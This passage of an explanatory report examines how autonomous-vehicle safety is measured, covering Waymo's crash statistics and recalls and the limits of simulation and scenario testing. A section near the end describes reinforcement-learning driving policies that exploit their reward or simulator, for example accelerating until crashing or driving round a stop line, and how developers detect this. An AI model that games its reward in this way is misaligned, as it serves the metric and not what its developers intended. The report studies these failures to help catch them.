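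Such a comparison can leave out how a driver behaves before a hazard appears. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (quoted by Blad, 2026, in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the modelled driver also started at 17 mph, the comparison does not address whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave in that area.

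### Outside checks and other fleets

Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers after 7.1 million miles (2024) and 56.7 million miles (2025). The peer review supports the method more than the latest totals, which Waymo updates itself. Outsiders can check those totals because the crash data come from mandatory reports to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the report numbers and the miles driven. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that the methods can change between editions, so a trend across old editions may partly reflect changes in the calculation.

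A peer-reviewed study of insurance claims, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo's participation, found that Waymo's cars had no bodily-injury claims over 3.8 million miles and 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers. By the rule of three, zero claims in 3.8 million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8 per million miles. A later study, covering 25 million miles, found some bodily-injury claims, at a rate 92% below that of human drivers. The rate was 90% below that of newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment.

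The most independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Its researchers read reports of 736 crashes on public roads and judged that 22% were serious enough for a police report. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate for such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate. This measure includes minor crashes, so it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82%, but it supports the same conclusion. The study's weak point is that the researchers had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported.

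IIHS had mileage only for Waymo, so it could only count crashes for other fleets. It found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. Ten crashes would be a poor record over one million miles but a good one over 20 million. To compare fleets, a regulator therefore has to require companies to report miles as well as crashes, preferably with driverless miles listed separately.

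### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed, and drove on. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April.

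Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the defect was that cars on faster roads might slow for such water but not stop. Perception had therefore worked well enough for the car to stop, and the failure was in the decision. The filing does not identify which part of the software made this decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether a learned planner was responsible.

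On the day of the event, Waymo changed its maps and weather limits to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from fast roads when the flood risk was high. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. The restriction protects passengers, but the policy will respond to a flood as it did before until the software changes.

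Total mileage is a poor measure of how safely a policy handles a rare hazard such as deep water on a fast road. If one mile in a million involves that hazard, 271 million miles contain only 271 encounters. Restricting the cars in bad weather also gives them a slight advantage in the comparison with human drivers, because human crash records include people who drive through storms.

### Freeway construction zones

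The freeway failures continued after two rounds of changes. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

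According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Giving one hazard too much priority is a planning error that can arise in any planner that weighs one danger against another. For example, a car may reduce its risk from fast traffic by moving into a lane full of workers.

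Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. It reached all vehicles capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after more of the company's cars entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing the filing, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6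 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

This doesn't contradict the crash statistics, which exclude freeways, but it weakens the rule of three's assumption that failures are independent. Cars that run the same software share its faults, and seven of them made similar mistakes on one day. A fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles without meeting the condition that triggers a fault, then fail repeatedly within hours.

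A second recall filed on 19 November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, in a crash on 8 May a Waymo stopped at an officer's signal, then moved forward and hit another vehicle after crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. A policy based on a Markov decision process could make this mistake if the state included only what the sensors can see now and not the officer's last signal. Waymo has not published enough detail to show whether that was the cause.

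### School buses

US drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymos in Atlanta and Austin stopped for buses and then drove past them while the signals were still on. News reports prompted NHTSA to investigate, and cameras on Austin's buses recorded many of the violations.

According to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This conflicted with the need to wait for a bus, because the software could classify a waiting car as an obstruction and make it drive off. The fault affected software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, and Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November.

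Violations continued after the update, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four in Austin. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one case, on 12 January 2026, based on preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board. The car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. The board's account shows that remote assistants can introduce errors into a driverless system as well as correct them.

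On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had worked. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's report on the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. The faulty releases were on the road for about three months, and almost a year passed between the fix and the review, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate had dropped. Investigators need the number of encounters with stopped buses as well as the number of violations. If the fleet met 2,000 stopped buses a week, 15 weeks without a violation would put the upper limit on the violation rate at one in 10,000 encounters. A lack of citations is weaker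 evidence, because a citation requires someone to record and report the violation.

These incidents also barely affect the crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases, so a fleet can break a law that protects children and still have an excellent injury record. Makers should therefore monitor such violations as warning signs, alongside crashes.

### What the miles are evidence for

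The road record is evidence about everything that kept the cars out of crashes, including cameras, lidar, radar, detailed maps, the layer that checks trajectories, weather limits and remote staff. It doesn't justify crediting the learned planner with the whole 82% reduction, because a mediocre planner with excellent sensors and good checks might do equally well. To measure the planner's share, Waymo could report how often the checking layer overrode it and what would probably have happened otherwise.

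Pooling software versions can also hide a less safe release. Waymo combines all its driverless miles because smaller groups give less certain results, which is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect. But suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles at 0.67 injury crashes per million, and a new release doubles that rate over the next 20 million. The combined rate rises only to 0.72, still 81% below the human benchmark. Over those 20 million miles, the new release would have about 27 injury crashes, compared with about 13 for the old software, so anyone with miles and crashes listed by release could spot the change.

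Even separate figures for each release could not establish a single release's death rate. If a fleet drives three million miles a week and replaces its software after eleven weeks, roughly the time between the two releases in the school-bus recall, each version gets 33 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is about nine per 100 million miles, eight times the US average. The fleet would replace its software several times before it had driven enough miles to test one version's death rate.

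Treating each release as a completely new car would go too far in the other direction. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only miles, whereas developers have other reasons for confidence before a car goes on the road. The researcher and colleagues ask how much driving adds to that confidence, including after the car or its use changes. They find that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the initial confidence.

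Suppose a retrained policy is either ten times as safe as the average human driver or twice as dangerous. One team has good evidence from testing and gives the dangerous case a 10% chance. A second team has little evidence and gives it 50%. After 50 million miles without a death, the first team should lower its figure to about 4%, but the second only to about 26%. Miles driven before the retraining can justify the lower starting figure if the developer shows that retraining left the relevant behaviour unchanged or improved it. Waymo's miles can't do this for a different company's planner, such as the one by Mazouchi and colleagues, because that planner shares neither Waymo's software nor the systems around it.

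## What can simulation and scenario tests not show?

Simulation and scenario tests cannot show how often a policy will crash on real roads unless someone has checked the simulated drivers, sensors and hazards against real ones. Developers still need simulation because road tests put people at risk and build up miles too slowly to test each new software version. Rare events are the hardest part of a simulator to check, which is a particular problem for risk-averse controllers because their caution depends on the modelled probabilities of those events.

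### Making rare crashes common

Even in simulation, most driving is uneventful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated an automated car on 400 m stretches of two-lane highway, in traffic modelled on recorded driving. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs, so they needed 190 million runs to estimate its crash rate to within 30%.

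Importance sampling cuts this number by simulating dangerous events more often than they occur in normal traffic, then giving each one less weight:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that run's events in normal traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test.

Suppose that in a hypothetical traffic model, another driver cuts in sharply in one of every 100,000 passes the car makes. The car crashes in a fifth of those cut-ins and never otherwise, so its crash rate is 2 per million passes. A tester puts a sharp cut-in into half of the simulated passes and, to correct for this, gives each cut-in a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 2,000 simulated passes there are about 1,000 cut-ins and 200 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 200 × 0.00002/2,000, or 2 per million.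 Ordinary simulation would need about 110 million passes for the same precision.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied this method to unsafe cut-ins. In 1,000 simulated miles, the modelled car faced challenges that would take 2 to 20 million miles of real driving to encounter. But the formula only works if every event that could cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the test. If the test never includes a motorcycle riding between lanes, more runs will not correct the estimate.

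### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without estimating how often they happen. A search algorithm controls the car's surroundings, such as a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the sensors, and tries to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as:

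maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

The s terms are the simulation's states, the a terms are the actions of the surroundings, and E is the set of failures. Suppose a crash could follow from either one hard stop, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or three milder events, each with a probability of 1 in 50. The three milder events together have a probability of 1 in 125,000, so a successful search returns the hard stop.

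*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing and found high-probability failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that the method tends to find unavoidable crashes and the same kinds of crash repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a wider range of failures. A search that finds nothing is still weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed a failure or the simulator may not contain the hazard.

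### Training traffic to cause crashes

Feng and colleagues use reinforcement learning to choose the dangerous events for importance sampling. The simulated drivers behave normally most of the time. At each moment, a neural network sets the probability that one of them does something adversarial, such as cutting in.

Such a network is hard to train because nearly all moments of driving are uneventful and give it nothing to learn from. Dense reinforcement learning removes those moments and joins up the critical ones. In an experiment that rewarded the network for causing crashes, the method removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to raise the crash rate, which it failed to do with ordinary reinforcement learning.

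In the trained traffic, the car crashed about once in 310 runs. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the one from normal simulated traffic. Reaching that estimate took an average of 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. The researchers also drove a real Lincoln saloon among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million, a reduction on the order of 100,000 times.

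Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the expected result is the same as in their model of normal traffic. The speed-up is impressive, but it doesn't make that model more accurate. The model is based entirely on recorded driving, and they go too far in arguing that its results therefore represent real-world safety, because recordings contain few examples of the rare manoeuvres that cause crashes.

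### Do simulated drivers react like people?

Replayed traffic that does not react to the car is a problem in training as well as testing. In *PerlAD* (2026), an end-to-end policy drove notably better as more of its training scenes contained vehicles that reacted to it.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how realistic simulated road users are. For each recorded scene, a simulator generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The evaluator uses these versions to calculate how probable the real outcome was for features such as speed and distance to other vehicles. *ECoSim* (2026) gives the formulas. The combined score runs from 0 to 1.

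*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator that needs far fewer parameters than learned models, scored 0.653 on the 2024 test. Feng and colleagues used SUMO for their track tests but controlled the vehicles with traffic models they had trained themselves, so this score does not apply directly to their results. SMART-R1, a learned model, scored 0.7855 on the 2025 test, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). The scoring changes from year to year, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

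This score is a poor measure of rare behaviour. If drivers make a certain dangerous manoeuvre once in 1,000 scenes, a perfectly accurate simulator will leave it out of all 32 versions 97% of the time. The evaluator can therefore hardly tell that simulator from one that never produces the manoeuvre. The score also gives little weight to some important behaviour. Red-light violations have a weight of 0.05 in the 2025 rules listed in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), so a simulator whose drivers routinely run red lights would directly lose at most 0.05.

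Developers have also begun to train on the score, which makes it less useful as an independent check. *RLFTSim* (2026), for example, uses it as the reward for fine-tuning simulated traffic. Testers also face a trade-off between score and control, because they need to be able to make a simulated driver cut in. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* reports that models without such controls dominate the top of the leaderboard, and its own controllable model scored 0.7145.

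The best current remedy is to use learned traffic that reacts to the car and to count dangerous behaviour separately. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) counts collisions, off-road driving and red-light violations among all moving road users, whereas the official score covers only selected ones. Developers have shown that learned traffic can resemble recorded traffic for eight seconds. But Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, warn that matching recordings does not establish realism once the automated car leaves the recorded path.

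### Simulated and real sensors

If a simulator is easier than real driving, a car can pass tests that it would fail on the road, and if it is harder, engineers waste time on failures that would never happen. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, of which 107 compared sensor data or perception results and only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. More realistic images may not change how a car drives, while a small timing error can determine whether it brakes in time.

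In the interview study *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), some of the practitioners interviewed at several companies said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce.

A second, more detailed simulator helps find some of these errors. *SimFusion* (2026) treats a disagreement as more serious when the car passes in the simpler simulator but fails in the detailed one, because a tester using only the simpler one would miss the failure. It therefore favours the detailed simulator where it predicts the two will disagree. Even when they agree, both can differ from real roads in the same way.

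Comparisons with physical tests are stronger evidence. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares pure simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual testing, and fully real tests, using a small vehicle with a camera and lidar. Such experiments can separate steering errors from perception errors. The tests were indoors, so they did not cover rain, low sun or motorway speeds.

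The most developed remedy is to run the same drives in both worlds and use the real results to correct the simulated ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, estimate the real average as:

average of (F − βG) over paired drives + average of βG′ over extra simulated drives

F is the real measurement, G is the simulated measurement for the same drive, G′ is a measurement from an extra simulated drive, and β depends on how closely F and G are related. For example, if β is 1 and the simulator overstates the gap to the nearest vehicle by 0.5 m in the paired drives, the formula subtracts 0.5 m from the average over the extra drives.

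For real drives through intersections, the method reduced the variance of the estimated distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9%. With 781 extra simulated drives, 138 real drives gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone. But the gain depends on the simulator. For a four-legged robot, simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and the basic method reduced the variance by less than 1%.

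Luo and colleagues state that they estimate averages, not the rare bad outcomes that matter most for safety. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, every F is zero, so the estimated β is also zero and the method estimates a crash rate of zero, even if the car often crashes in simulation. The method is useful for measures that vary on every drive, such as following distance, but a safety case still has to connect those measures to crashes.

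### Hazards missing from the catalogue

A scenario catalogue can only test for hazards that someone has recorded or imagined. Feng and colleagues describe six layers of a driving scenario: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. Their tests mainly cover road geometry and moving objects. Waymo's failures in construction zones and on flooded roads involved temporary changes and environmental conditions, so tests like these would not have covered them, however precise the resulting crash rate.

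Testers can make a catalogue of test scenes more complete by choosing scenes systematically from large recordings. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select cases from what they describe as the largest study of everyday driving. They look for a set that resembles real traffic and covers high-risk situations. This improves on picking scenes by hand, but it cannot select a hazard that was never recorded.

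Engineers can at least estimate how often vehicles will have kinds of encounter that are missing from the recorded data. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 100,000 recorded encounters include 50 kinds that appear only once, the probability that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 1 in 2,000. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would then have about five of an unrecorded kind every day. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide encounters into kinds, and it does not show which new kinds are dangerous.

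### When the road or the software changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a policy and the conditions it later operates in. It can make a policy less safe even if the software does not change, for example when a higher speed limit leads to vehicles approaching faster from behind.

Importance sampling is a partial remedy that takes little computation. In the invented cut-in example, suppose sharp cut-ins become twice as common. The tester can double the weights of those cut-ins and get a new estimate of 4 crashes per million passes without running another simulation. This is valid only if drivers cut in more often but in the same way as before. If they also cut in at higher speeds, the old runs may not include cut-ins at those speeds.

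Monitoring during use can detect some changes, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a large shift in the data may not affect safety, and an important shift may barely change an overall measure. They recommend judging a monitor by the relevant changes it misses, its false alarms, and how long it takes to detect a change.

Software updates also raise the question of which old tests still count. Some evidence suggests that testers can reuse accelerated tests. Feng and colleagues trained their test traffic on one modelled car, then tested a second with the same traffic, and again got an accurate crash rate about 1,000 times faster than by ordinary simulation. However, if an update introduces a failure in situations that the test traffic rarely produces, testers may need far more runs to notice it.

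Luo and colleagues propose replacing simulated results with logs from an earlier policy and correcting them with a small number of paired tests of the new one. That could greatly reduce the testing needed after an update. But their experiment with real cars used the same policy throughout, so it does not show how well the method works after the policy changes. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest a direct test that involves deliberately changing the software, repeating only the tests that seem relevant, and counting how many important failures a full retest would have caught.

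### Policies that exploit the reward or simulator

A reinforcement learner maximises the reward its developers wrote, which may not match what they wanted. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a large reward for speed produced a policy that only accelerated until it crashed. After the developers changed the reward, vehicles kept switching lanes endlessly, so the developers had to add a reward for driving in the rightmost lane. *CaRL* (2025) describes a reward with no term for progress, under which a car in reactive traffic would do best by never moving.

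These faults are easy to see, but the missing penalty that let the Tartu policy drive round a stop line was harder to notice. Risk aversion does not protect against such loopholes. If a simulator doesn't detect light contact between the sides of two cars, even the worst simulated outcome of a side-swipe has no collision penalty, so a more cautious risk measure won't make the policy avoid it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording real measures of performance separately from the reward, so that developers notice when only the reward improves. If a policy does something physically impossible, developers can check whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce it, which would indicate a bug in the simulator. Testing in a second simulator can also reveal problems, and the Tartu team found its stop-line loophole this way.

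Automatic detection and prevention of reward hacking are less dependable. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied 15,247 training episodes in games, simulated robots and other tasks. At best, their methods made learners exploit the reward 54.6% less often under controlled conditions, and they found the methods harder to use in practice.

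### Test scenes that influence training

A test becomes easier to pass if its scenes, or close copies of them, are in the training data. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping test data separate from the data used to train or calibrate both the policy and the simulator. Simulated traffic fitted to the test recordings may reproduce those scenes better than it handles new ones.

Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it. Suppose a team produces 20 versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and runs each through the same kind of 500-scene test. A typical version fails five scenes. If the results are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one version fails no more than one scene. The team would probably release that version and report a failure rate of 0.2% or less, although it is no safer than the others.

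The remedy is a hidden test that developers use rarely, with a new one for the final decision. Hidden tests revealed a failure in the delivery vehicle described earlier, which is encouraging but only one small demonstration. They lose value with repeated use because developers learn something about the test's contents from each result.

### When the controller and its test share a mistake

A risk-averse controller uses the probabilities of rare events to set its level of caution. If its developers test it in simulated traffic generated from the same probabilities, underestimating them makes the controller not cautious enough and the test too easy.

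In the invented traffic model used earlier, a sharp cut-in happens once in 100,000 passes. Suppose the true rate is once in 10,000. Slowing down first always carries a penalty of 10 units. Passing at full speed carries a penalty of 4 units, or 1,000 if the car crashes. As before, a fifth of sharp cut-ins end in a crash if the car doesn't slow down.

| If the car passes at full speed | Modelled traffic | Real traffic |
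|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million passes | 2 | 20 |
| Average cost | 4.002 | 4.02 |
| Entropic risk, α = 0.01 | 8.1 | 39.3 |
| Choice by average cost | Pass | Pass |
| Choice by entropic risk | Pass | Slow down |

The risk-averse controller would slow down if it used the correct probability. It uses the modelled probability instead, so it passes at full speed, just as a controller that minimises the average cost would, even though this is the situation its risk aversion was meant for.

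Suppose the developers accept up to 5 crashes per million passes. A test in the modelled traffic gives a rate of 2, so they accept the controller, although its real rate is 20. Importance sampling would not reveal the error, because its weights use the modelled probability. More runs would only make the developers more confident in the wrong rate. The highway simulation of Mazouchi and colleagues could not expose such an error, because it gave the planner the occupancy probabilities.

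Errors of this kind are plausible because rare events are hard to predict. Existing methods tend to be either too conservative or prone to overlooking dangerous events, according to *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In this example, the controller's choice becomes wrong once the true probability reaches about 1.5 times the modelled one. Engineers can calculate this margin for each important decision and put most effort into checking the probabilities where the margin is small.

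The best remedy is to count events that can lead to crashes, such as sharp cut-ins, in real recordings that neither the controller's predictor nor the simulator has used. Sharp cut-ins are much more common than crashes, so measuring their rate takes far less data. If the model is right, 50,000 recorded passes will contain an average of 0.5 sharp cut-ins, and the chance of three or more is 1.4%. If the true rate is ten times higher, that chance is 88%.

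In *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016) modelled cut-ins using more than 400,000 recorded lane changes, and found that a more flexible probability distribution made the simulation more accurate. This supports better modelling of cut-ins, but it does not show that a risk-averse controller using the improved model would be safer on the road. Luo and colleagues leave tail measures such as CVaR to future work, so their correction cannot yet be used to check the scores that such a controller relies on.

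Developers can also raise the modelled probabilities of dangerous events before the controller uses them. Multiplying the cut-in probability by ten would make the controller in this example slow down, but it would also make it slow down unnecessarily wherever the original model was right.
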